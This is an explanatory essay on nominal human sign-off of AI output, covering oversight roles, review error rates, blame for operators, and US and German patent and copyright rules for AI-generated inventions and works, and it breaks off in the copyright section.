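# Nominal human involvement: when a person signs off on AI output mainly because the law requires a person

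## Why laws require a human, and when that human is nominal

Nominal human involvement is a human step in an automated process that formally satisfies a legal requirement but has almost no effect on the outcome. The step may be a signature, a click on an "approve" button or a name on a form. It arises because many laws attach a right, an exemption or a responsibility to a human author, inventor or decision-maker, and those laws still apply when software performs most of the task. A company may then name an employee as the inventor of a molecule that a program found, or pay a clerk to confirm scores that the clerk cannot check.

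Nominal human involvement goes by several names. *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) uses "quasi-automation" for a system that would be fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps its results. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for review by someone who lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The title of *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) refers to vendors mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a product look safe. A human in the loop is usually a person who must approve each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and can step in if needed.

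### Three kinds of attribution rule

An attribution rule is a legal rule that makes a right, an exemption or a responsibility depend on a human having made or decided something. Legislators wrote many of these rules when only humans could make or decide things. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, traces the law's unstated reliance on human labour back to the Code of Hammurabi. Other, more recent rules require a human deliberately. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government.

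Some attribution rules grant a right only if a human made the thing. A US patent requires a human inventor who conceived the invention, which patent law defines as forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. An invention that no human conceived cannot be validly patented, so an applicant whose software did the inventing has a strong reason to find a person to name.

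Other laws lift a restriction if a human takes part in the decision. In the United States, software that diagnoses disease may count as a medical device, and its maker must then take it through a costly Food and Drug Administration process before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that makes recommendations to a health professional, if the professional can independently review the basis for them. Crootof and colleagues point out that the exemption depends on what the designer intends, and that the process need not actually rely on a human. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, which alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, its team worked closely with officials to make sure that the system qualified as decision support. This shows only that developers pay attention to the legal boundary; nothing suggests that Duke's doctors were nominal. European data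 protection law creates a similar incentive to involve a human by attaching extra duties to "solely automated" decisions, those made about a person without meaningful human involvement.

Other rules impose duties that only an answerable person can carry. Washington State lists the professions whose members may prescribe drugs, so one of those people must write the prescription even when a program recommends the drug. Such a rule is partly about skill, but it also ensures that somebody could lose a licence if the prescription is reckless.

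Even when no rule requires a person, the law can give organizations a reason to add one. US courts have struck down algorithmic decisions for inadequate procedure, and adding a person weakens that kind of challenge. If courts tend to hold the person nearest an accident liable, a system's designer also benefits from having someone there. A company that adds a signer may therefore be responding to a statute, a fear of lawsuits, or both, which complicates any claim about why it did so.

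### The two-question test

A person's involvement is nominal if the outcome would have been the same without their step and the step exists only because a rule requires it.

Whether a person affects the outcome should be judged against what would happen if the machine's output took effect by itself. If the comparison were with a missing signature, every signer would pass wherever nothing takes effect until a person signs. A single case is also not enough to judge a reviewer. Someone who approves a hundred correct outputs has changed nothing, but may still be a good reviewer if they would have stopped a wrong one. For an inventor or an author, the comparison is between the finished work and what the software would have produced without that person's contribution.

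Asking whether a person is involved mainly because of a rule excludes steps that exist for other reasons. A bank might keep an employee at the counter to announce a computer's decisions because customers prefer to hear bad news from a person. The employee changes no decision, but the bank would keep the job even if no law required it. Conversely, a firm may hire a reviewer only because a rule requires one, and if the reviewer then stops many errors, the rule has worked. Whether the rule is the main reason is usually the harder question to answer, because it takes evidence of motive or a comparison with places without the rule.

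Human reviewers can make many honest errors without their involvement being nominal. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and start recovering money from them with no human involved, and a later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues cite an error rate of 44 percent for accusations in which a human reviewer took part. That rate is still very high, but unless the reviewers happened to see much easier cases, they changed many outcomes, so their involvement was not nominal.

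A review's speed alone does not prove much about whether it is nominal, because the time needed depends on what the reviewer has to find out. Wagner cites an estimate by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average twelve seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. An experienced officer may well be able to compare a face with a passport in that time, but it would hardly be enough to work out why a program had flagged the traveller as a likely smuggler. Human involvement is meaningful, rather than nominal, when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them.

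### How many errors a reviewer stops

For decisions that software makes in bulk, a short formula puts numbers on the question about outcomes:

wrong outputs stopped = N × e × d × a

The expected number of errors that review stops is N × e × d × a, where N is the number of outputs, e is the share that are wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices a wrong output, and a is the chance that a reviewer who has noticed can act on it and does. Because the terms multiply, review stops no errors if any term is zero. Even an excellent reviewer therefore stops none without the authority to act.

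*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: the overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Understanding mostly affects d, and the other conditions mostly affect a. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, lowers d. In one experiment, radiologists read mammograms markedly less accurately when the AI's suggestion was mistaken. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, concludes from this bias in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a decision becomes equivalent to an automated one when the person accepts the output primarily because a machine produced it. The EDPS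 disclaims any legal interpretation.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and 5 percent of them, or 50, are wrong. The table compares two ways of reviewing the outputs. The values of d and a are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Time per output | d | a | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Reviewer hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27 | 23 | 167 |
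| Ten seconds | 0.05 | 0.5 | about 1 | about 49 | under 3 |

The slow review needs about twenty-one people working eight-hour days. One person can do the quick review in a morning.

Now suppose a rule exempts the firm from an expensive obligation if a person reviews every output, but doesn't specify how. Slow review and ten-second review both earn the full exemption, so the firm only has to compare the remaining costs. Slow review takes about 164 more hours and stops about 26 more errors, which comes to about 6.4 hours of pay for each additional error. A lender that would itself lose more than that on each bad loan has reason to pay for slow review whatever the law requires. When the loss falls on someone else, such as an applicant wrongly turned down, ten-second review is the cheaper way to comply. On the same figures, a firm that loses less than about 2.2 hours' pay per error would not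 employ even the ten-second reviewer without the rule, and that reviewer is nominal on both questions.

Wilson and colleagues make the same complaint about the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn. They argue that it left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms an incentive to claim that a human was in the loop without giving further details.

The formula is crude because it treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes. It is still good enough to show a problem with the most popular evidence about rubber-stamping, the override rate, which is the share of machine outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. If neither reviewer in the table overrides a correct output, the ten-minute reviewer overrides 2.7 percent of outputs and the ten-second reviewer about 0.1 percent. But if the software improves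 until it errs once in a thousand outputs, the ten-minute reviewer's rate drops to about 0.05 percent, which is lower than the ten-second reviewer's rate with the original software.

Wagner holds that an operator who only very rarely disagrees with the machine very likely has too little agency. That inference is weaker when the software is highly accurate, because even an attentive operator would rarely have reason to disagree. Kasneci and Kasneci allow for this, noting that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, this may reflect "either strong model performance or ceremonial review". They propose that organisations record the time spent per case and plant known errors among the outputs to see how many the reviewers catch. Unlike the override rate, the share of planted errors caught is a direct estimate of d.

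### Necessary links and people who can correct

A person whom the law requires can have two different roles. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls involvement constitutive when the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person, and corrective when the process runs by itself but the person can prevent, change or override the result. It compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A system that acts only once a human approves has a gate, and a system that allows a human a limited time to veto has a switch. These may look nearly alike on a screen, but if the person does nothing, the system with the switch acts and the one with the gate does not.

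A mandatory sign-off is still a gate when it becomes routine, so a person who clicks "approve" on every output is necessary to each decision but oversees none of them. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for a corrective role held by someone prepared and able to intervene. They argue that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory one at a gate. They read the wording of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as pointing to a gate, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring a working switch. A switch can also be nominal if the person at it does not understand the dashboard. But gates particularly appeal to anyone who must prove compliance, because they produce a signature for every case.

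Chiodo and colleagues use computer science to describe a program that consults a person at certain points. They count a consultation as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the option of halting the program doesn't count. If a route planner presents one route for the driver to accept or reject, the driver is doing what they call trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice determines the result. The driver has the most influence when driver and program work out the route together from the start. Trivial monitoring leaves the person very little to contribute, but it is not the same as nominal involvement, because a person who can only say no may still say it at the right moment, and they call stopping the machine a crucial safety role.

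According to the same paper, closer involvement, with more questions and answers passing between person and program, makes it easier to see what went into a result but harder to establish whose choice caused a failure. Lawmakers who want one person to be clearly answerable are therefore drawn towards requiring a single signature at the end, the arrangement most open to rubber-stamping.

### What the person is there to do

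Whether a powerless person counts as a failure depends on why lawmakers required a person, which they seldom state. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles. A person in a corrective role fixes errors, allows for circumstances the software does not account for, or counters bias. A person in a resilience role takes over or shuts the system down in an emergency. Both roles require the power to act. A person in a justificatory role gives reasons for a decision, which requires understanding it but not the power to change it. A person in an accountability role can be held responsible, although the Verfassungsblog essay finds it unclear whether a human's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Dignitary roles rest on the view that letting a machine alone decide something important about people degrades them.

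The other four roles require less of the person. A friction role slows the system down, which might be useful in high-frequency trading. A "warm body" role preserves somebody's job, and an interface role helps people deal with the software. A stand-in role shows that somebody has responded to automation, whether or not the response works. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve as stand-ins.

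A step can therefore be nominal in its effect on outcomes and still serve a purpose, so it would be unfair to treat every such step as a sham. The problem arises when one role passes for another, which is why Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser distinguish apparent from actual human involvement in *Strange Loops*. In their example, a clerk at the motor vehicle office hears the public's complaints but has no power over what the computer allows. Professions that want to keep their jobs have an obvious motive to argue that they catch errors. If a legislature grants an exemption because it expects a doctor to catch mistakes, a doctor who only provides reassurance does not meet that expectation.

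Requiring a person to correct a system's errors can fail even when lawmakers sincerely want the errors corrected. Crootof and colleagues warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers add a person to supply whatever the software lacks and assume that the strengths of the two will add up. But the combination may be slower than the software alone without making better decisions than a person would.

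### The moral crumple zone

Accountability is the role most likely to harm the person who fills it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

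One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of a critical water level, and the operators concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The early coverage concentrated on the operators, although plant managers had left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks and engineers had designed the misleading control room.

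These operators were not nominal, since their actions made the accident worse. A moral crumple zone is a mismatch between control and blame, and it can affect people who act as well as people who merely sign. Elish also distinguishes it from ordinary scapegoating because the blame follows from how the system divides work between human and machine. Not every automated system produces one. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known from the machine that anything was wrong, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software before the public heard of the accidents.

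The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a harder case. Uber was testing the car with a safety driver at the wheel. Drawing on the accident investigation, Chiodo and colleagues report that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Wagner cites driving studies in which people needed around ten seconds to regain even basic control. Uber's system had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Elish reports would probably have stopped the car in time. Criminal liability nonetheless fell on the driver and not on the company. The driver bore some of the blame, having looked down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, when the whole job was to watch the road. But people are known to do this job badly, and the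 driver had spent nineteen minutes in self-driving mode with nothing else to do before the emergency.

### Liability as a defence of the nominal signer

A signer who seldom changes anything is arguably still worth keeping, because people who may lose a licence or face a lawsuit look harder at what they sign, and an injured person needs someone to hold to account. Crootof and colleagues accept this argument where the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They add that liability rules often don't require these conditions, so a designer can benefit from including a human who has just enough nominal control to look blameworthy.

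In the formula, liability may raise d, because a worried reviewer pays attention, and it may raise the part of a that depends on nerve. It does not give the reviewer more time, data or authority. If fear of a lawsuit doubles the ten-second reviewer's d to 0.1 and raises a to 0.9, the reviewer stops 4.5 of 50 errors. Under the same threat, a reviewer whose objections change nothing would still stop none, and one who was free to spend ten minutes on a doubtful case, or to refuse to sign, might do much better.

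Fear of blame can also discourage people from correcting the software. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because of what will happen to them if its recommendation later proves correct. If they follow the recommendation instead, they can blame the software for any error. Only the employer can lengthen a ten-second review, and it has less reason to do so when liability falls on the signer, because it then loses less from each error.

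Wagner concludes that people with little agency should not carry much liability, and he counts heavy liability on the operator as a sign of quasi-automation. These arguments are all about incentives, and neither he nor Crootof and colleagues measured whether liable signers catch more errors than others. On that reasoning, the defence holds for a physician who can disregard a program's advice and order another test, but not for the police officers in Wagner's study of border searches, who in practice must search whomever the program selects and are held personally responsible for the mistakes.

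An injured person also does not always need a signer to claim against. IDx-DR, a system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor's intervention, has its own malpractice insurance.

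## Patents: naming a human inventor for what an AI found

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application date. A US patent needs a human inventor, so a company whose software has found a valuable molecule must name a person or go without the patent. The patent office seldom checks whether that person was the inventor, but a competitor the company sues years later has a strong reason to check.

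### What a US applicant must show

A US application must name every inventor, and each normally signs an oath or declaration stating that they believe they are the original inventor, or an original joint inventor, of something in the application. A company can apply in its own name, but the inventors own the rights first, and the company gets them only because the inventors have transferred them or have a duty to, usually under an employment contract.

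Conception requires a definite and permanent idea, specific enough for someone of ordinary skill to carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan does not qualify, but the inventor need not know that the idea will work. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had already formed the idea of using the drug AZT against HIV when researchers at the National Institutes of Health confirmed that it was active against the virus. The court held that confirming this did not make those researchers co-inventors.

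The idea must also match what the patent claims. Claims are the numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing, and each one needs an inventor. A chemist may therefore be an inventor of a treatment but not of the compound it uses.

When several people work on an invention, courts use the Pannu factors, named after a 1998 case, to decide who counts as a joint inventor. Each joint inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice (making it and showing that it works). The contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining well-known science to the others.

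### Thaler v. Vidal

Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, challenged the requirement that an inventor be human. In July 2019 he applied for US patents on a "fractal container" and a "neural flame" and listed a program called DABUS as the sole inventor of both. He maintained that he had contributed nothing to their conception. He submitted the inventor's oath on the program's behalf, along with a document that purported to assign its rights to him.

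The patent office refused the applications. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) based on the wording of the statute. Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the invention. The Supreme Court reads "individual" as a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Federal Circuit found no such indication. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never as "itself". It also requires a sworn statement of belief, and nothing in the record showed that software can form beliefs.

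The judges did not examine whether DABUS had invented anything, because the patent office had not disputed Thaler's account. They also expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance. The case therefore settles who may be named as the inventor, but not how much that person must have done. Thaler lost because he was candid about the program. An applicant who filed the same container under a human name would have passed the check that stopped him, but might not have been able to swear the oath truthfully.

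### From "significant contribution" to "tool"

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has since given two different answers to the question that the court left open. Its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) required a person working alone with AI to satisfy the Pannu factors, as if the software were a colleague, and to contribute significantly to every claim. The office acknowledged that software may do things that would make a human an inventor, but said this did not rule out a patent if a person had also contributed enough.

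The office added some principles for judging whether a person contributed enough to be an inventor. A person who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor, but one who words the prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Recognising that an output is an invention does not necessarily count, especially if its usefulness would be apparent to anyone skilled in the field. Building or training a model for a specific problem can count, but owning or overseeing the model does not count by itself.

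In November 2025, under a new director, the office rescinded all of this. According to the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the Pannu factors apply only to joint inventorship among humans. AI is not a person, so one human working with AI raises no question of joint inventorship. The office compares AI to laboratory equipment and research databases, and asks only whether the human conceived the invention under the ordinary test. The office said the change carries out a January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI, IPWatchdog reported in *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach*.

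It is unclear whether the 2024 or the 2025 version is stricter. Suppose an engineer works out half of a new valve and a model supplies the rest. In 2024 the engineer's half would have been enough to be named the inventor if it was significant. In 2025 the office asks whether the person knew every element of the claimed invention in enough detail for others to build it. Read literally, that demands more of the engineer, who has no human partner to supply the missing half. But the engineer could learn that half by reading the model's output. The office notes that courts have long let inventors use the ideas of others, and says that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools. It does not say what happens when the model's idea is the whole invention.

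The 2025 version is looser in day-to-day examination. In both versions the office presumed that the inventors named on the form are the true ones. But in 2024 it also told examiners to weigh the evidence carefully, to ask for information where they had a reasonable basis for doubt, and to reject any claim to which no human had contributed significantly. It reminded applicants to disclose evidence that AI had made a contribution credited to a named inventor. The two-page 2025 notice contains none of these instructions, although the duty of candour remains in the office's regulations. Even in 2024 the patent office expected that applicants would "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship", whereas the Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material.

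The rules for foreign applications also changed slightly in the same direction. Some countries may let an applicant list a person and an AI system as joint inventors, but an applicant who then files in the United States has to leave the AI system off the form. In 2024 the patent office wanted the form to list the people "who significantly contributed" to the invention, while in 2025 it asked for the people whom the foreign application identified as inventors.

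Both documents are the office's reading of the statute and of earlier cases, and a judge who disagrees does not have to follow them.

### Who conceived DN1?

In 2025 Aarti Krishnan and colleagues published a study in the journal *Cell* in which generative models designed new antibiotics without starting from predefined chemical fragments. The models produced nearly 30 million candidate structures, and after filtering by criteria set in advance, 22 went forward for synthesis and testing. One of the 22, called DN1, was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers did not know its structure until a model generated it.

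If an applicant claims DN1 itself as a new compound, there is a good argument that no human conceived it. Before the models ran, the team had a problem, a method and some criteria for success, which courts would call a research plan. Testing the compound afterwards may not help, because in *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970) a court held that the person who first confirmed a structure's activity was not its inventor, since someone else had already thought of the structure. If a human chemist had drawn DN1 and handed it to the team, that chemist would be at least one of the inventors and perhaps the only one. Using a program instead removes that inventor without adding to the team's contribution.

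The opposing argument is that nobody came before the DN1 team, because conception takes place in a mind and the law recognises only human minds. MacMillan, by contrast, lost to an earlier human inventor, and the scientists who confirmed the activity of AZT came after people who already had the complete idea. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the patent office's tribunal decided that the inventor of a compound nobody had previously conceived was the researcher who identified the active structure among several candidates. A list of 30 million structures is hardly a definite idea of an antibiotic. Somebody had to find out which of them killed bacteria, and the statute covers a person who "discovered" an invention as well as one who invented it.

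This side also has support from a doctrine in chemistry and other unpredictable fields, where courts sometimes accept that an inventor completes the idea only when an experiment succeeds. The USPTO relied on this doctrine in 2024 when it suggested that a person who experiments successfully on an AI system's output might qualify as an inventor. Under that guidance the DN1 researchers would have had a strong claim, and a stronger one if they had built or trained the models for this problem. The 2025 notice does not mention experiments on AI output, but the doctrine comes from the courts, so an applicant can still rely on it.

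Patent law on plants suggests the opposite. The USPTO noted in 2025 that someone who finds a new plant, recognizes that it is unique and propagates it still cannot patent it unless they contributed to its creation. If judges applied the same rule to molecules, choosing and testing one would not be enough to patent it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an idea must originate in the inventor's mind or need only be complete there. DN1 probably has no inventor if the idea must originate there. If it need only be complete, anyone who reads and understands the output has the whole structure in mind, so the requirement excludes almost nobody. The argument from testing avoids both extremes because it depends on how much remained to be discovered after the model had finished. Quite a lot did, since 22 compounds were still untried. If the software had ranked DN1 first and correctly predicted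 its effect, the researchers would look more like the scientists who confirmed that AZT worked.

Other projects involve more human direction. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a disease target, the enzyme TNIK, and a drug that blocks it, rentosertib. Its researchers told the software which regions of the enzyme the drug should bind to, then made and tested the structures it proposed. They therefore chose part of the solution in advance, but not the molecule itself. Whether they count as inventors matters commercially, because Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. In another 2025 study, researchers identified an immune signal, TNF, as a promising target in a rare disorder called Castleman's disease. Separately, an AI system that scored approved drugs against diseases ranked adalimumab, which blocks TNF, as its top candidate, and a patient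 who received it went into long-term remission. A person who had already decided to block TNF would have had most of that idea without the software.

People may have less to do in future. Tencent's ORI system, described in 2026, proposes enzyme sequences and revises them using test results. It designed an enzyme that stays active at about 85 degrees Celsius, far above what its natural counterparts tolerate. When a system also selects candidates and learns from the tests, human selection and testing provide little support for naming a person as the inventor.

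None of this establishes who invented DN1 or rentosertib, because real disputes are decided on laboratory notebooks and testimony, and nothing suggests that anyone has named a false inventor for either. By the two-question test, the DN1 researchers were not nominal even if a court would deny that they conceived the compound, because without them the models would have produced a very long list of structures and no antibiotic. A person could also be nominal and still meet the legal test. A manager who merely studies a finished output might have a complete idea of the invention, and so satisfy a literal reading of the 2025 guidance, without having affected the outcome.

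### Why a false name survives filing and may fail in court

A patent examiner mostly compares the claims with earlier publications and patents. The examiner does not visit the laboratory or question the inventors, and the application looks the same whether the person named on it designed the molecule or had no part in designing it. A defendant in a patent lawsuit, however, can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and has a strong motive to do so because no one can be held liable for infringing an invalid patent.

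Checking inventorship only when there is a lawsuit gives applicants a reason to name a person falsely. An applicant who names software is certain to be refused, while one who names a person gets a patent worth V unless a challenger later proves the name false. If p is the chance that a court ever considers inventorship and q is the chance that the challenger then wins, the false name is worth about V × (1 − pq). Even if p and q are both one half, the applicant keeps three quarters of the value on average. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out any penalty for a false oath. It also treats losing a patent as no worse than never having had one, which is wrong for a drug company that has since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on trials. Competitors also tend to attack the most valuable patents, so p is likely to be highest for patents with the highest V.

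The Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc.* (2026) did not involve AI, but it shows how an error in naming inventors can invalidate a patent. In 2013 the owner of Fortress, which sells railings, thought of a cable railing sold as a preassembled panel, and an employee sketched it. The prototype's cables twisted when tightened, so Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress obtained two patents that named only its owner and its own employee as inventors.

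Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, in 2021, and during the lawsuit Digger learned about Lin and Huang. Fortress agreed that both were co-inventors. It found Lin and added him to the patents, but Huang had left his job in 2016 and given no contact details. The statute lets a court correct such an error only after notice to "all parties concerned" and a hearing. Fortress argued that Huang was not a party concerned, since being named could only benefit him. The court disagreed. Fortress could not notify Huang, so it could not have the patents corrected. On 2 April 2026 the court held both patents invalid. It also rejected Fortress's argument that naming one true inventor is enough.

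IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) describes the decision as precedential, so it binds lower courts in later cases. The outcome for these particular patents may still change. Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed on 4 May, reports that the company searched again for Huang after the ruling and found him. The company had asked the patent office to add him, but the office had not yet done so.

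Even a successful correction can come too late. *Patent Case Summaries March 18, 2026* (Alston & Bird, 2026) describes a case in which the company Implicit added a missing inventor only after the patent office's tribunal had ruled against its claims. The Federal Circuit agreed that Implicit could not use the correction to reopen the decision.

An AI system would be harder to add than Huang, because it can never be a legal inventor. Within two weeks of the ruling, the law firm Crowell & Moring connected it to AI in *Who Invented That?* (2026) and warned patent owners to watch for inventorship problems when they use AI. Some patent lawyers go further and argue that if a model's contribution would have made a human a co-inventor, the patent omits an inventor and nobody can correct the omission. Volpe Koenig, in *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor*, use the same reasoning to argue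 against treating AI as a joint inventor, since doing so would invalidate patents that leave it out.

The objection that a patent omits the machine as an inventor seems weak. In *Fortress Iron* the court derived the duty to list every inventor partly from the statutory definition of joint inventors as "individuals collectively", and since *Thaler v. Vidal* an individual has meant a human. Leaving a program off the list therefore does not omit an inventor under the statute. The greater danger is that the human who is listed did not conceive the invention. If that person is the only one named, the owner would have to remove the name and would have no other inventor to add. The USPTO accepted this in 2024, when it said that a claim to which no human had contributed significantly must be cancelled or amended.

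As of December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether a person who relied on AI conceived the resulting invention. The prediction that such patents are at risk therefore rests on older cases about human collaborators, and judges could still follow the patent office and treat AI as a tool.

### A prediction that nobody has tested

Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, suspects that in response to the 2025 guidance "applicants will lie about who made AI-generated inventions", that the office will let them, and that the patents will be vulnerable if their owners try to enforce them. He wrote this in a LinkedIn comment that PC Mag reported in *US Patent Office* (2025).

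This is an informed guess about incentives, and Lemley offered no figures. Nobody appears to have measured how often applicants name a person for an invention that no person conceived. That would be hard to measure from patent files alone, because a false name looks the same as a true one. Researchers could compare patents with scientific papers about the same molecules, since scientists have good reason to describe their software's role fully in a paper. But a mismatch wouldn't prove that the applicant lied, because an applicant can sincerely believe that selecting and testing a compound amounts to inventing it, as the DN1 example shows.

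Because every patent application must name a human inventor, applicants clearly have a reason to supply a name even when an AI found the invention. But there is almost no evidence of what applicants do in practice, and the requirement alone does not show that many of the people named contributed nothing.

### Germany's more forgiving rule

Thaler also applied for a German patent on the container. The Federal Court of Justice, in *DABUS* (2024), agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but accepted one of the four ways he proposed to fill in the form. It refused to let him name DABUS as the inventor, care of himself, or to name nobody. It also rejected a version that named Thaler as the inventor but added to the description that DABUS had created the invention, because it found that this left the inventor's identity unclear. It accepted the version that named Thaler as the person who had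 prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

The accepted version and the rejected one before it describe the container's origin in much the same way, but the accepted version presents the program as Thaler's means of finding the invention rather than as its creator. A similar application failed in the United States, where Thaler had maintained that he contributed nothing to the conception of his inventions.

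German law makes this easier because it requires less of the named person. According to the Federal Court of Justice, a human contribution that significantly influenced the overall result is sufficient, even if it is not inventive by itself. The court left open whether owning the system would be enough, or whether the person must do something closer to the invention, such as training the model, starting the search or choosing among its results. Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Germany AI cannot be named as inventor*, read the decision as requiring only some human influence, which need not be substantial. That goes further than the court did, since it required significant influence but did not define it. The court held that the form naming Thaler as inventor was in order and that the patent office does not normally check whether the name is correct. It did not find that Thaler was in fact the inventor.

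Their reasoning rests partly on the factual claim that no existing system searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence, which would mean there is always somebody to name. But if starting a program were enough, the requirement would exclude almost nobody, and the public would learn very little from the name. The consequences of a wrong name also seem milder than in the United States. The court explained that a mistake has no direct effect on the application, and that a person who claims to be the true inventor can demand the rights and a correction of the record. That protects a scientist whose employer has left her out, but when the true source was a program, there is nobody to make such a claim.

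Germany accepts contributions that might not amount to conception in the United States, which reduces the need to lie. But it also allows a person to be named as an inventor after doing rather little.

### Filing without an inventor

Patent lawyers in the United States have proposed removing the requirement to name a human inventor. Congress would replace the word "individual" in the definition of an inventor with "inventive entity", so that the term could include software. It would also repeal the inventor's oath and let any legal or equitable owner of an invention apply for a patent, whether or not the owner had obtained the invention from a human. *Thaler v. Vidal* would not prevent these changes, because the court based its decision on the statute and not on the Constitution.

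Under the proposal, an applicant would gain nothing by naming a false inventor, and a patent would not fail merely because no human conceived the invention. Supporters argue that without this change, companies will keep their discoveries secret and investors will avoid drugs with doubtful patents. Both predictions are plausible, but the Federal Circuit called Thaler's similar argument about innovation speculative, and regulators require drug companies to disclose a good deal, which limits what they can keep secret.

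Ownership is a bigger difficulty. A patent now belongs first to its inventors, and anyone else's title derives from theirs. If a scientist at a university uses one company's model on another company's data, it is unclear who would be the "legal or equitable owner" of the resulting molecule. Contracts could settle this among the parties who sign them, but Congress would still need a default rule for everyone else, and the proposal does not include one.

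Human inventors could also be harmed, because an employer that no longer had to name anyone could more easily overlook a scientist who had made the invention. The Federal Circuit observed in *Fortress Iron* that inventorship has legal, financial and ownership consequences which an inventor is entitled to contest. Congress could limit this harm by allowing applications without an inventor only when the owner declares that no human conceived the claim.

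The proposal would also settle whether inventions that no human conceived should have patents at all. In 2024 the USPTO gave a reason to refuse such patents, which is that they might keep human inventors from building on the knowledge they cover. That worry becomes concrete when a model generates 30 million structures in one project, although an owner would still have to show that each claimed compound was new, useful and not obvious.

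A more modest reform would keep the human name and require a statement of what the software did. This would produce the data needed to test Lemley's prediction. The USPTO said in 2024 that its examiners could already request information about inventorship. But a competitor might later use an honest statement as evidence to void the patent, so applicants would have reason to play down the software's part. Congress could remove that reason by providing that AI involvement never invalidates a patent. The lawyers who proposed owner filing considered and rejected a rule like this, because people who had invented nothing could then exaggerate their role without risking the patent.

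## Copyright: claiming a human author for AI-generated work

Copyright gives the author of a text, picture or song the exclusive right to copy and distribute it. In the United States the author must be human, just as an inventor must be, but a copyright applicant loses less by admitting to the use of AI. A patent claim fails if no human conceived it, but a person who made part of a picture and used software to make the rest can still have a copyright in their own part.

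A US copyright exists as soon as someone creates the work. People register anyway, because the owner of an American work generally can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has granted or refused registration. Courts also presume that the facts on a registration certificate are true.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, who tried to patent inventions in the name of his program DABUS, also tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his program the Creativity Machine as its author. According to Reed Smith's *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act*, the Copyright Office refused him, relying on his own statement that the program had worked "without any creative contribution from a human actor."

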